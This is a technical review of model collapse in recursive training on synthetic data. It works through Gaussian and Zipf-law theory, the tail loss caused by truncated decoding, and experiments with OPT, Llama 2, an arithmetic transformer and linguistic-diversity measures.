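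With the settings that the proof requires, the approximation's variance estimate is almost exactly the variance of the absolute values of the data. Taking absolute values folds the left component onto the right one, which works well when the two barely overlap. When they do overlap, folding makes the variance too small even with unlimited data. If μ and σ both start at 1, as in one of the paper's simulations, an infinite sample gives variances of 0.64, 0.52 and 0.45 in the first three generations, while μ rises to 1.17, 1.22 and 1.24. The estimator moves the components apart, creating a gap that the original distribution didn't have. For overlapping components, the theorem therefore combines sampling error with a learning error that narrows the model even without it. For well-separated components, that bias is negligible, and the result is much closer to a pure effect of sampling.

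Exact maximum likelihood can instead merge the components. In some samples the only solution is $\hat\mu = 0$, where the width accounts for all of the spread, and the next dataset then comes from a single Gaussian. The equations yield two components again whenever a later sample is somewhat flatter than a Gaussian, which happens by chance in more than half of the samples drawn from one. The loop can therefore produce two clusters from data that has only one, at positions unrelated to the original clusters.

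The model fixes both weights at one half, so neither component can disappear. This excludes the loss of a rare cluster, the form of tail loss that matters most in clustered data. If the loop also re-estimates the weights, and the clusters are far enough apart to tell which one each point came from, each cluster's count follows the same recursion as a word's count. With 100 samples in total per generation, a cluster with 2% of the data has a 13% chance of disappearing in the next generation and about a 70% chance within ten. A rare cluster that survives also narrows faster than a common one because its sample is smaller. If its count stayed at 20 for 55 generations, its standard deviation would typically fall to about a quarter of the original.

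*A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) analyses a version of the two-component loop in which every point is labelled with its component. Its theorem guarantees that the error stays limited if a constant share of each training set, such as 10%, is real data, but this guarantee disappears as that share approaches zero.

Shumailov and colleagues also describe mixture experiments in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. They report that the speed of convergence depended heavily on the problem and that complete collapse did not always occur. Later models did, however, tend to generate points that were more probable under the original model. The analysis above gives reasons to expect the speed and extent of collapse to vary, because the overlap between components, their weights and the fitting procedure all affect the outcome.

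### When bad fits add false tails

Sampling error alone makes the typical Gaussian narrower, but expressivity and learning error can make it narrower or wider. Shumailov and colleagues write that each source of error can make collapse worse or better. A few calculations that assume unlimited data, and so have no sampling error, show how.

A single Gaussian fitted to two equal clusters centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 5. It merges the clusters into one broad peak, and its density at zero, in the sparse region between them, is more than three times the true density. Its outer tails are also too heavy. Values beyond 5 in either direction make up 0.135% of the original data but 2.5% of the model's output, about 19 times as much.

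If the loop then continues with 100 samples per generation, sampling error starts to narrow the Gaussian, but the share of a typical model's output beyond 5 takes about 70 generations to fall back to the true share. Until then, a count of extreme outputs would make it look as if the loop had increased variety. Even when the share matches at about generation 70, the model has not recovered the original distribution, because it still has one peak where the data had two.

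The same mismatch removes most of a true tail when one cluster is rare. Suppose that 95% of the data lies around 0 and 5% around 6, each cluster with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to this data has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 1.65. Values above 5, nearly all of which belong to the rare cluster, fall from 4.2% of the data to 0.2% of the model's output. Values near 3, which almost never occur in the data, become 14 times as likely. Even with infinite data, one round of fitting damages the rare cluster more than many rounds of sampling would.

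This kind of expressivity error causes damage only once, but learning error can recur. For example, a kernel density estimate sums small Gaussians of fixed width, one centered on each data point. This smooths out the random gaps in a sample, but it also adds the square of that width to the variance in every generation. With a width of 0.2, the clusters at −2 and 2 each have a variance of 2 after 25 generations, and the share of output beyond ±5 has risen from 0.135% to 1.7%. After 75 generations, the clusters have merged into a single peak, but the model still covers every region of the original distribution.

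More flexible models can fail in less predictable ways. Shumailov and colleagues describe how an overfitted model may assign high density to regions where the training data had no points. Samples from these regions then enter the next model's training set as if they were real data. They note that greater approximation power can either counteract sampling noise or compound it.

Random training errors have much the same effect as a smaller sample. Suppose that every variance estimate carries an extra random error of 5%, centred on the right value. With 10,000 samples per generation, the variance then shrinks about as fast as it would with 740 samples and no extra error. Larger samples don't reduce this extra error. In the noisy-estimator simulation in *ForTIFAI*, the standard deviation went to zero within 1,000 generations, while with the usual estimator it drifted only slightly from its original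 value. The appendix describes the noise as standard normal, but noise that large would soon turn a variance near 1 negative. The simulation must therefore have scaled or limited the noise, which makes its speed of collapse hard to interpret.

*ForTIFAI* also proposes a training objective that deliberately pushes in the other direction. Its truncated loss ignores any training example to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold. For a Gaussian centred on zero, this amounts to training only on points more than *a* standard deviations from the centre, which multiplies the variance by

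$$\eta(a) = 1 + \frac{a\,\phi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)},$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal variable. Leaving out points within 0.3 standard deviations of the centre, about a quarter of the data, raises the variance by 30%. Leaving out those within one standard deviation multiplies it by 2.5.

The proposal is to choose the threshold so that this widening offsets the narrowing in the rest of the loop. In a simulation with 10,000 samples per generation and slightly narrowed sampling, a threshold of 0.85 delayed collapse substantially, but at 0.80 the variance could diverge. In a mixture simulation in the appendix, the ordinary fit collapsed quickly and the truncated loss again delayed collapse. The wrong threshold can replace lost tails with false ones, and choosing it well requires knowing how much the rest of the loop narrows the distribution. Even if the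 two effects balance exactly, only the average variance stays constant. In a typical run the variance would still shrink, for the same reason as before, though very slowly with 10,000 samples.

### How fast the sample must grow

Since sampling error shrinks with sample size, a replacement loop could in principle avoid collapse by drawing more synthetic data in every generation. Xu and colleagues work out how much more. Their simplest case is a Gaussian with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean. If the real dataset has M points and synthetic dataset t has $M_t$ points, the estimated mean after T rounds of fitting has variance

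$$\frac{1}{M} + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{M_t}.$$

With a constant sample size, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without bound. If the sample doubles each time, the total never exceeds 2/M, twice the error of a model trained on the real data. Linear growth in the sample size is not enough to bound the total, because the sum of 1/t diverges, but growth proportional to $t^{1+s}$ is enough for any positive s, because the sum of $1/t^{1+s}$ is finite. Xu and colleagues credit the 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues with this result for a Gaussian toy model, and they extend it to a broad class of unbiased estimators whose errors shrink at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size.

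The probability that the final estimate stays close to the truth is guaranteed to approach 1 as the original dataset grows, but this doesn't rule out a large error for a given small dataset. Xu and colleagues ran simulations for 2,000 generations, starting from 100 real points, to estimate one parameter each of a normal, an exponential and a gamma distribution. With a constant sample size, the average error kept growing for all three. When the sample size grew as $t^{1.1}$, the average error levelled off, although some runs still ended far from the true value.

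The same sum governs the tails when the variance is unknown, because the typical logarithm of the variance falls by about $1/M_t$ in each generation. Starting from 100 real points, the typical standard deviation behaves as follows:

| Points in synthetic dataset t | Points in dataset 100 | Typical standard deviation after 100 synthetic datasets | Eventual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60% of the original | 0 |
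| 100 × t | 10,000 | 97% | 0 |
| 100 × t^1.1 | about 15,800 | 97% | 94% |
| 100 × t² | 1,000,000 | 99% | 99% |

The theoretical threshold is sharp but makes little difference in practice. With linear growth in sample size, the standard deviation goes to zero, but it would take around 10^59 generations to fall by half. Over any realistic number of generations, the first few small samples cause most of the damage, and later growth can't undo it.

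Biased estimators can need faster growth in sample size, because biases in the same direction add up directly, while random errors partly cancel and only their squares add up. If the bias shrinks in proportion to $M^{-\rho}$, Xu and colleagues prove that growth as $t^{1+s}$ with any positive $s$ is still enough when $\rho$ is at least 1. Maximum likelihood often meets this condition. For example, its estimate of the rate of an exponential distribution has a bias of about $1/M$ of the true value. When $\rho$ is below 1, the growth exponent must exceed $1/\rho$, so $\rho = 1/2$ requires growth faster than $t^2$. With an exponent between 1 and $1/\rho$, the estimate drifts away with a probability that tends to 1. If the bias doesn't shrink with more data, no growth schedule prevents collapse.

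One experiment compares two estimators of a mean that have the same expected squared error in a single generation. The first is unbiased but uses only 100 of the 200 available points. The second uses all 200 and adds a constant of about 0.07. After 100 generations, the unbiased estimator's typical error is about 1 in each dimension, while the biased estimator has drifted by about 7.

Training on synthetic data also sometimes moves a model closer to the truth by chance. For the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian, with constant sample sizes, the first model trained on synthetic data is closer to the true mean than the model trained on real data in about 35% of runs. After nine synthetic rounds, this falls to 19%. Xu and colleagues prove that the probability never exceeds 50% under any sample-size schedule and does not depend on the size of the original dataset.

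## How truncated decoding removes rare outputs even with unlimited data

Larger samples slow the loss caused by sampling error, but they can't restore rare outputs that the decoding rule discards after the model has computed their probabilities. Suppose a model has learned that "heron" follows a certain phrase with a probability of exactly 0.005, and that more likely words already fill 95% of the distribution. Top-p sampling at 0.95 sets the probability of "heron" to zero there, so the word never follows that phrase, even in a billion draws. A successor trained on all of those draws only learns the truncated distribution more precisely than it would from a smaller sample.

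Sampling error raises a rare word's frequency in some runs and lowers it in others, leaving the average unchanged, so it is mainly a source of variance. Truncated decoding lowers the frequency in every run, which makes it mainly a source of bias.

Developers accept this bias because a real model's unlikely outputs include many of its mistakes. Alemohammad and colleagues point out that most synthetic data is biased towards quality, either by an automatic setting or by people picking the best results.

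### Ten rounds with a perfect learner

If every model learns its training distribution exactly, only the decoding rule can change the distribution from one round to the next. Top-p at 0.95 keeps the most likely outcomes that together hold at least 95% of the probability, then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The next round cuts up to 5% of the rescaled distribution, so the remaining outcomes hold at least 0.95², or about 90%, of the original probability. After ten rounds they hold at least 0.95^10, or about 60%. If every outcome is very improbable, the total is close to that minimum, and each remaining outcome is about 1.67 times as likely as it was at the start.

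The missing 40% can include nearly all of the distinct outcomes. Many natural datasets roughly follow a Zipf law, in which the item of rank i has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. For an endless list of items with β = 3/2, the most common one has a probability of 38%, and repeated top-p sampling has this effect:

| Rounds of top-p at 0.95 | Items left | Their share of the original probability |
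|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 95% |
| 2 | 62 | 90% |
| 3 | 29 | 86% |
| 5 | 12 | 78% |
| 10 | 5 | 67% |

The share stays above 60% because the rule cannot remove a fraction of an item. The loop has stopped removing items by the ninth round, when the least likely of the five remaining items has 5.1% of the rescaled probability. The other four total only 94.9%, so top-p at 0.95 keeps all five. Top-p at 0.95 always stops removing items once each remaining item has more than 5% of the probability, which leaves at most 19 items.

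With top-k sampling and a perfect learner, only the first round removes outcomes, because the k most probable outcomes are still the k most probable after rescaling. Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes rare outcomes rarer in every round. At 0.9, each round raises every probability to the power 1/0.9 and rescales, so ten rounds amount to a power of 2.87. A word that was one-tenth as likely as another is then about 1/740 as likely.

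These figures describe a single choice, but a language model applies the rule at every word. If each step cuts 5% of the probability, the twenty-word passages that can still occur after one round originally accounted for only 36% of the total. Real passages lose less where the next word is nearly certain, because the rule has little to cut there. Long phrases still lose variety much faster than individual word choices.

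### Sampling bias in a Gaussian

Alemohammad and colleagues apply their sampling-bias scale λ to the Gaussian loop, where λ = 1 again means faithful draws. Each generation fits a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ (for one variable, the variance), then draws the next dataset from $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \lambda\Sigma)$. With λ = 0.9 and unlimited data, ten rounds leave 0.9^10 ≈ 35% of the original variance, or 59% of the standard deviation. Scaling the covariance by λ is the same as sampling at temperature τ = λ, because raising a Gaussian density to the power 1/τ and rescaling it multiplies the variance by τ.

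The share of values more than two original standard deviations from the mean falls from 4.6% to 0.07%. The share beyond three falls from 0.27% to about 0.00004%, roughly a 7,000-fold drop.

With M samples per generation, the typical logarithm of the variance falls by about 0.105 per round because of the bias and by a further 1/(M − 1) because of sampling error. With 100 samples, the bias reduces it about as much in one round as sampling error does in ten. With a million samples, the loss from sampling error is negligible, but the loss from the bias is still about 0.105 per round.

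Alemohammad and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero for every λ up to 1. They treat the variance in the biased loop as the variance in the unbiased loop multiplied by λ raised to a growing power, so the bias can only speed up a collapse that would happen anyway. The bias also limits how far the mean drifts. At λ = 0.9 and 100 samples per generation, the expected squared displacement of the mean never exceeds 0.09 of the original variance, a typical shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. With unbiased sampling, the expected squared displacement has no upper limit. A biased loop can therefore keep producing realistic outputs near the centre of the data while their variety disappears, and a check on precision alone would miss the loss.

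The same researchers ran a less idealised version with normalizing flows, neural networks that reshape a Gaussian into a more complicated distribution. They trained the first flow on 10,000 points from a curved two-dimensional distribution and continued for 16 generations. The tails disappeared even with faithful sampling, but the loss was greater at λ = 0.75.

Fresh real data limits the narrowing but doesn't remove it. If a tenth of every training set is real and the rest comes from the previous model with λ = 0.97, the variance, as a fraction v of the original, settles where v = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.97v. This gives v ≈ 0.79, however large the dataset. In Alemohammad and colleagues' simulations of such mixtures, the benefit of larger datasets also tapered off, even for λ close to 1.

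A generation rule can also push outputs outwards. In *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024) train a second image model on the first one's output. They use the difference between the two models to estimate the distortion that this training causes, then generate images by adjusting the first model in the opposite direction. They report that, at some settings, the models did not degrade over 100 generations in a training loop that kept the original real images. Their main measure is an average distance between real and generated images, so the result is weak evidence about rare images.

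### A cutoff puts a floor under the error

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, ICML 2024) presents a theory of how much a cutoff harms a later model and whether more synthetic data can make up for it. In the theory, item frequencies follow a Zipf law with exponent β above 1. The items can stand for words, facts or skills, and each has one correct answer. The learner, which Marcus Hutter analysed in 2021, memorises the answer to every item it has seen and fails on all others.

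The training set consists of T draws from a model that produces only the k most common items. The test items come from the full original distribution. If $p_i$ is the original probability of item i and $q_i$ its slightly higher probability after the cut, the expected error is

$$E = \sum_{i>k} p_i \;+\; \sum_{i\le k} p_i\,(1-q_i)^T .$$

The first sum covers items that the cutoff removes, on which the learner always fails. Replacing this sum with the integral of $x^{-\beta}$ from $k$ to infinity gives a quantity proportional to $k^{-(\beta-1)}$.

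The second sum covers items that could have appeared in the training set but did not. The factor $(1-q_i)^T$ is close to 1 for items with a probability well below 1/T and close to 0 for those well above it. The boundary lies where $i^{-\beta}$ is about 1/T, at a rank of about $T^{1/\beta}$. The items beyond that rank have a total probability proportional to $(T^{1/\beta})^{-(\beta-1)}$. Adding the two parts gives the law

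$$E \asymp T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta} + k^{-(\beta-1)},$$

where ≍ means "equal up to constant factors". The first term shrinks as the training set grows, and the second doesn't depend on T at all. They are equal at $T = k^\beta$. Well beyond that point, more synthetic data brings almost no improvement, which Dohmatob and colleagues call a loss of scaling.

For β = 3/2 and k = 1,000, the second term is 1,000^(−1/2), or about 0.03, and the two terms meet at 1,000^(3/2), or about 32,000 samples. Putting the constants back in gives these errors:

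| Training samples | Error with faithful draws | Error with a cutoff at rank 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 32,000 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 2.4% |

With few samples, the cutoff helps slightly because no draws go to items beyond rank 1,000. A developer who compared faithful and truncated data at 10,000 samples would see no difference, but at a million samples the truncated data gives more than twice the error.

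The learner has lost every item beyond the first thousand, but its average error is only 2.4%. The minimum error equals the combined original probability of the missing items, so it can be small even when many items are missing.

The floor also depends heavily on β. Items beyond rank 1,000 make up 0.06% of the original probability at β = 2 and 47% at β = 1.1. Word frequencies in natural text usually have a β closer to 1 than to 3/2, so the worked example may understate how much of a language lies beyond a fixed rank.

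A larger model doesn't remove the floor either. Dohmatob and colleagues also analyse a learner that stores its answers in a matrix of limited size, which adds a third term to the error. Enlarging the matrix shrinks this term but leaves the cutoff term unchanged.

### Treating a finite sample as a cutoff

The same law can describe sampling error. If the first model is a frequency table built from $T_0$ real draws, it mostly lacks items with probabilities below about $1/T_0$, so the sample acts like a cutoff at

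$$k \approx T_0^{1/\beta}.$$

Training on a finite sample also cuts off the tail. If the probability of the output at rank $i$ falls as $i^{-\beta}$, a model trained on $T_0$ draws loses most outputs beyond a rank of about $T_0^{1/\beta}$, which is about 1,000 for β = 3/2 and 32,000 draws. A second model trained on $T$ draws from the first then has an error of order $T^{-c} + T_0^{-c}$, with c = 1 − 1/β. This cutoff moves to rarer outputs as $T_0$ grows, whereas a decoding cutoff stays where the developer sets it.

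The comparison holds for the error but not for the probabilities of individual items. In a finite sample, the chance that an item appears falls gradually as items get rarer. In this example, it is 66% for the item at rank 500 and about 13% for the item at rank 2,000. A decoding cutoff at rank 1,000 always excludes the item at rank 2,000.

For n generations of synthetic data, with $T_0$ draws at each earlier step and T draws for the final learner, Dohmatob and colleagues repeat the argument n times and add up the terms:

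$$E^{(n)} \asymp T^{-c} + n\,T_0^{-c}.$$

The added error grows linearly with the number of generations, n. On this account, collapse begins once n is well above $(T/T_0)^{-c}$, so large datasets at the earlier steps can delay it. If each earlier dataset is 1,000 times as large as the final one and c = 1/3, the accumulated error matches the error from the final sample after ten generations.

The derivation is informal, and it overstates the growth for sampling error alone. Under Suresh and colleagues' survival formula, an item is as likely to survive k rounds of sampling as to appear in a single sample of $g_k T_0$ draws. Since $g_{10}$ is 0.172, ten rounds lose as many items as one round with about a sixth as many draws. With β = 3/2 and 32,000 draws per round, the error is 3.0% after one round and about 5.3% after ten, whereas linear growth would bring it to about 30%.

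The most vulnerable items disappear first, while many of the rare items that survive have gained extra copies and are less likely to be lost later. Over many generations, the error grows roughly as $n^c$, here the cube root of $n$, so the linear rule works as an upper bound. For a fixed number of generations, the unspecified constants can account for the difference.

Dohmatob and colleagues also multiply the decoding term by the number of generations, n, which changes it from $k^{-(\beta-1)}$ to $n\,k^{-(\beta-1)}$. This linear growth requires the cutoff to remove more of the tail in every generation. A fixed top-k rule with a perfect learner adds no loss after the first round. Repeated top-p sampling with p = 0.95 is much closer to linear at first, because it can remove 5% of the original probability in one round, 23% in five and 40% in ten.

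Their simulations help separate the two causes. They used a model that predicts each item from the one before it. The first generation was trained on 100,000 real samples, and later generations on up to a million synthetic samples from the previous generation's best model. With faithful sampling, they describe the collapse as mild and attribute it to the finite initial sample. Performance fell much faster with top-p at 0.9, and a temperature of 0.9 also caused a strong decline.

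### Temperature changes the slope of the tail

For a Zipf law, the model's score for item i is −β log i plus a constant. Dividing by the temperature τ turns it into −(β/τ) log i, so the new probabilities are proportional to

$$i^{-\beta/\tau}.$$

The new exponent is β' = β/τ, so a temperature below 1 makes it larger and the probabilities fall more steeply with rank. At τ = 0.9, an exponent of 1.5 becomes 1.67 after one round and 4.30 after ten. After those ten rounds, the most common item has 94% of the probability, up from 38%, and the chance of drawing the item at rank 100 has fallen from about one in 2,600 to one in 430 million.

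The error law follows from the same boundary argument. The training set now misses most items beyond rank $T^{1/\beta'}$, and in the original distribution those items have a total probability proportional to

$$T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta'} = T^{-\tau(\beta-1)/\beta}.$$

One round of sampling at temperature τ therefore multiplies the scaling exponent by τ. For β = 3/2, halving the error takes 8 times as much data with faithful sampling and about 10 times as much at a temperature of 0.9. After ten rounds at 0.9, halving the error takes nearly 400 times as much data, assuming each intermediate model learns perfectly.

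Dohmatob and colleagues give the correct formulas for the exponent and the error, but the surrounding text describes the relationships backwards. They write that larger values of β mean longer tails, that temperatures above 1 narrow the tail, and that narrowed data has an exponent β' below β. With β' below β, their error formula would make synthetic data better than real data, which contradicts the slower improvement they describe. A proof in the appendix uses β' at or above β, as the derivation requires. The latest revision, dated 31 May 2024, still has the reversed wording.

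Temperature creates no error floor for a learner that needs to see each item only once, because every item keeps some probability and a large enough dataset eventually includes it. A model that must reproduce frequencies still fails, because with unlimited data it learns the steeper distribution exactly. In principle, someone who knew the temperature τ could recover the original distribution by raising each learned probability to the power τ and rescaling, but no such calculation can recover items whose probability top-k or top-p has set to zero.

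### What the memorising learner leaves out

Smoothing, which the memorising learner lacks, can bring a lost word back into a loop with faithful sampling by giving the word a tiny probability. Truncated decoding mostly prevents this, because top-k and top-p remove words with such low probabilities. Smoothing then helps only if it lifts the word above the cutoff in at least one context.

Generalisation is a more serious omission. The learner fails on every item it has not memorised, whereas a neural network may infer the answer to a new item from related examples or have learned it in pretraining on other text. Either would lower the floor by an amount the theory can't predict. Dohmatob and colleagues tested their predictions on two networks that can generalise, a small model trained on arithmetic and Llama 2.

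A single ranking of all items also describes language poorly, because the probability of a word depends on what comes before it. "Heron" is rare overall but likely after "great blue", so top-p sampling would keep it there but cut it after "the". A model can therefore lose a word's less expected uses without reducing the number of distinct words it produces. Dohmatob and colleagues extend the theory by giving each context its own ranking of continuations. The floor for β = 3/2 stays at about $k^{-1/2}$, although the error is now the distance between the learned and true probabilities of the next item.

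In that theorem, the cutoff applies to the continuations, while the contexts keep their original frequencies. In generated text, each new word becomes part of the context for the next. If the decoding rule removes "heron" from most sentences, the next corpus also has fewer examples of what herons do, even when the verbs are too common for any cutoff to remove. When Dohmatob and colleagues generated sequences of 100 items with top-p at 0.95, the cuts to single words narrowed the tail of whole-sentence perplexity instead of giving it a sharp edge. They think this is probably because the individual cuts combine in many ways. A smooth perplexity histogram is therefore not evidence that the decoding rule kept every possible word available.

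## Experiments with language models trained on their own text

Experiments with language models usually combine the causes of tail loss that the proofs and simulations treat separately. The models learn from finite data, fit it imperfectly and, in most of the studies below, generate text under a rule that favours likely words. Most of the loops also take in information from human text at every generation, through pretrained weights or human-written prompts. How much tail loss a study reports depends on these choices and on whether it measured average prediction, variety or particular items.

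### The *Nature* experiment with OPT-125m

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, meaning they continued training the existing model on a smaller dataset, the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-2. They cited carbon emissions as their reason for not training models from scratch. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's average perplexity from 115 to 34.

To make the next dataset, they cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model continue each block for another 64, using beam search with five candidates. The continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on this dataset, had it continue the original blocks, and repeated the process for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds to see how much the outcome varied.

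In one arm of the experiment, each model trained for five epochs (passes through the data), and no original text stayed in the training set. Perplexity on real test articles rose over the generations. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which must mean an increase, because perplexity started at 34 and the plot's scale runs from 35 to 60. At the resulting perplexity of 54 to 62, a model gives each token of real text 37% to 45% less probability, on a geometric average, than a model at 34 does. It still predicts Wikipedia much better than the untuned model, so it still learned something from the synthetic text.

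In the other arm, each generation's training set included a random 10% of the original data, and training lasted ten epochs. Performance fell only slightly. Shumailov and colleagues credit the retained data, which is plausible, but the arms also differ in the number of epochs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retaining data.

Their perplexity histograms, described earlier, shifted towards text that the first model rates as likely and developed a new tail of errors. The shift reduces variety by removing unusual human text, but the errors increase it by adding unusual text that no human wrote.

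One published example begins with a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model continues with revival churches but contradicts itself, saying that an 18th-century church "dates from the late 19th century". By the fifth generation the continuation is a list of languages, and by the ninth it is a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. The example is good evidence of incoherence but illustrates tail loss poorly. "Kyrgyz" and "jackrabbits" are rarer than most words in the first model's answer, so the number of rare words could well rise across these passages.

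Many of the later outputs repeat phrases, as language models also do without recursive training. To rule out repetition as the cause of the decline, Shumailov and colleagues reran the loop with a repetition penalty of 2.0, which lowers the score of words already used. The later models did even worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. The decline therefore doesn't depend on repeated phrases in the training data. But a strong penalty also distorts the text. Ordinary English repeats "the", commas and the name of its subject, so a model trained on text that avoids such repeats would predict real articles badly in any case.

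### What the OPT result does not separate

Beam search favours likely text and makes no random draws, so the result is a poor test of sampling error, although that error can still enter through the finite training set. Both arms used beam search, so comparing them does not show how much of the damage it caused.

The human-written prompts probably slow tail loss. Even in the condition without original data, every continuation follows 64 tokens of real Wikipedia text. If a prompt mentions a heron, the model is more likely to mention it again, so rare names and topics return to the training data in each generation. Shumailov and colleagues also used real validation text to choose the best model to carry forward, and they point out that collapse could be more pronounced in practice.

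Average perplexity is also a poor measure of rare content here. If the whole rise from 34 to 54 came from tokens that make up 5% of the text, each of those tokens would have to become about 10,000 times less probable. If they made up only 0.5%, the factor would be about 10^40. Most of the rise must therefore come from ordinary words that later models predict less well. The experiment is good evidence that average performance falls with this recursive training, but it doesn't establish which rare words or facts disappeared, or how fast.

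### Llama 2 and a 2% share of real text

Dohmatob and colleagues ran a larger recursive training experiment with Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to test their prediction that extra synthetic data stops helping. They cut Wikitext-103, a bigger collection of Wikipedia articles, into about 2.2 million overlapping sequences of 128 tokens. Given the first 96 tokens of each sequence, the model generated the last 32, with top-p and temperature both set to 0.9. Fine-tuning and testing used only the predictions for those 32 tokens, so no model learned to reproduce the human-written prompts.

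The researchers adjusted a small set of added weights, 0.062% of the total, and left the pretrained model otherwise unchanged. They always generated the next dataset with a model trained on only half of the data, so each model could produce more text than it had learned from. This made a shortage of samples an unlikely explanation for any tail loss.

The researchers plotted the loss on real text against the size of the training set. Text from the first fine-tuned model helped, but its benefit tapered off as they added more. Text from the next generation helped much less. This pattern fits the theory of truncated decoding, in which more samples cannot make up for missing outputs. It would also fit systematic errors in the model's writing, which a larger sample would still contain. Since every generation used the same decoding settings, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

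A small share of real data changed the result considerably. In the theory, suppose that real text makes up a share π of the training set, and that the synthetic text lacks every item beyond rank k. Improvement then resumes once the training set reaches a size of about

$$T \approx \frac{k^{\beta}}{\pi}.$$

At that point the real data alone contain about $k^\beta$ samples, enough to include items just beyond the cutoff. For β = 3/2 and k = 1,000, if 2% of the data are real, the turning point comes at about 1.6 million samples in total. After that, the error falls roughly as if the real samples were the only data. Dohmatob and colleagues call this delayed improvement "grokking", a term for progress that resumes after a long plateau.

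Every round of fine-tuning in the Llama 2 test used synthetic data mixed with a random 2% of the original text, or about 44,000 real sequences for the full set of 2.2 million. This greatly reduced the damage, and the loss curve resembled the predicted plateau and recovery.

The theorem applies exactly only to tasks in which each item has one correct answer. The researchers point out that a text model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic distributions can't get closer to real text than the mixture is, so they expect an S-shaped curve instead of full recovery. The Llama 2 recovery was in average loss, which does not establish that rare names or facts came back.

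### Answers that an arithmetic model never learns

Dohmatob and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is more informative about individual items because its answers are separate items with known frequencies, which are rare in ordinary text. A transformer receives two whole numbers up to a million and predicts their greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both. For random pairs, the probability that the answer is k falls as $1/k^2$, so the answers follow a Zipf law with β = 2. The answer is 1 for about 61% of pairs and 7 for about 1.2%.

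After training on 300 million correct examples of greatest common divisors written in base 10, the model could predict 13 of the answers from 1 to 100. For pairs with other answers, it gave the largest divisor it had learned that also divides the true answer. For example, it answered 10 for 140 and 210, whose greatest common divisor is 70. Its accuracy on random pairs was still 85%, because a few common answers account for most pairs.

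The researchers had models of this kind label new random pairs, and then trained fresh models on the labels. After a billion examples, they compared the results with those of models trained on correct answers. The number of divisors learned, out of 100, depended on the base in which the numbers were written:

| Base | Original model | New model, generated answers | New model, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
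| 10 | 13 | 13 | 31 |
| 420 | 38 | 38 | 40 |
| 1000 | 22 | 22 | 33 |
| 2017 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 2023 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 4913 | 17 | 17 | 31 |

Adding generated data never made a model better than the one that produced the answers. But with little training, generated answers sometimes worked better than correct ones. In base 1000, a model learned 22 divisors from 90 million generated answers but only 14 from the same number of correct answers. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that generated answers smooth away the hard cases, providing a cleaner signal early on.

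"A Tale of Tails" uses the term "un-learning" for the divisors missed by models trained on another model's answers to greatest common divisor problems. The term is loose, because these models never learned those divisors in the first place, and the test covers a single generation. Rarity only partly explains the gaps. In base 10, the original model learned 100, the answer for about one pair of numbers in 16,000, but not 3, the answer for nearly 7% of pairs, because divisors related to the base are easier to recognise from the digits. The new models also lacked whatever the original had failed to learn, including some fairly common answers.

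Models trained on a mixture of correct and generated answers generally took longer to learn something new as the generated share grew. With half of the answers generated, 7 of 10 runs in base 2023 learned a divisor that the original model had missed. They typically needed 1.14 billion examples, compared with 530 million for correct answers alone. With 73% generated, none of the 30 runs across three bases succeeded before the researchers stopped them, in most cases after about 3 billion examples. The theory predicts that these runs would eventually have succeeded, but the experiment was too short to test that.

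### Variety in words, grammar and meaning

Measures of diversity reflect tail loss more directly than average perplexity does. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OPT-350M in a replacement loop for six generations, starting each generation from a new copy of the pretrained model. They tested it on summarising news articles, completing abstracts of computational linguistics papers, and writing stories from short prompts. Every generation used human-written prompts.

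One of their measures is the share of three-word sequences in a fixed amount of output that are distinct. It fell in every generation of every task:

| Task | Decoding | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | top-p 0.1, temperature 0.3 | 81.1% | 68.5% | 49.2% |
| Scientific abstracts | top-p 0.5, temperature 0.5 | 75.0% | 48.3% | 29.5% |
| Stories | top-p 0.9, temperature 0.7 | 70.6% | 44.2% | 38.6% |

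The first model trained on human text, so only the change from generation 1 to generation 6 measures what the loop added.

Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity declines fastest in story generation, the most open-ended task. Measured by distinct three-word sequences, this is true only of the initial drop from human text to the model's first output. From generation 1 to generation 6, the share of distinct sequences fell by 13% for stories, 28% for news summaries and 39% for abstracts. The tasks with stricter decoding rules lost more, but the tasks also differ in subject, length and amount of data, so the study can't show whether open-endedness or decoding caused the difference.

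Their claim is better supported for grammar. They parsed each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations and measured the average distance between trees. From generation 1 to generation 6, this distance fell by 54% for stories and 50% for news summaries. For abstracts, it fluctuated and ended 8% higher. Diversity of meaning, measured as the average distance between numerical representations of sentences, barely changed, but the sentences fitted together less well.

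A common feature of the training data could also come to dominate the output. Abstracts in the training data often link to code or a dataset. In a printed example, the third-generation model adds several links to one abstract, and the fifth-generation model adds even more, many of them in sentences with nearly the same meaning.

For stories, Guo and colleagues also added human text that no earlier model had been trained on, about a fifth of each training set by their description of the split. This reduced the decline in diversity only slightly. In the OPT-125m and Llama 2 experiments, much smaller shares of real text reversed much of the rise in average loss. The models and tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that a recovery in average loss is a poor guide to whether diversity has recovered.

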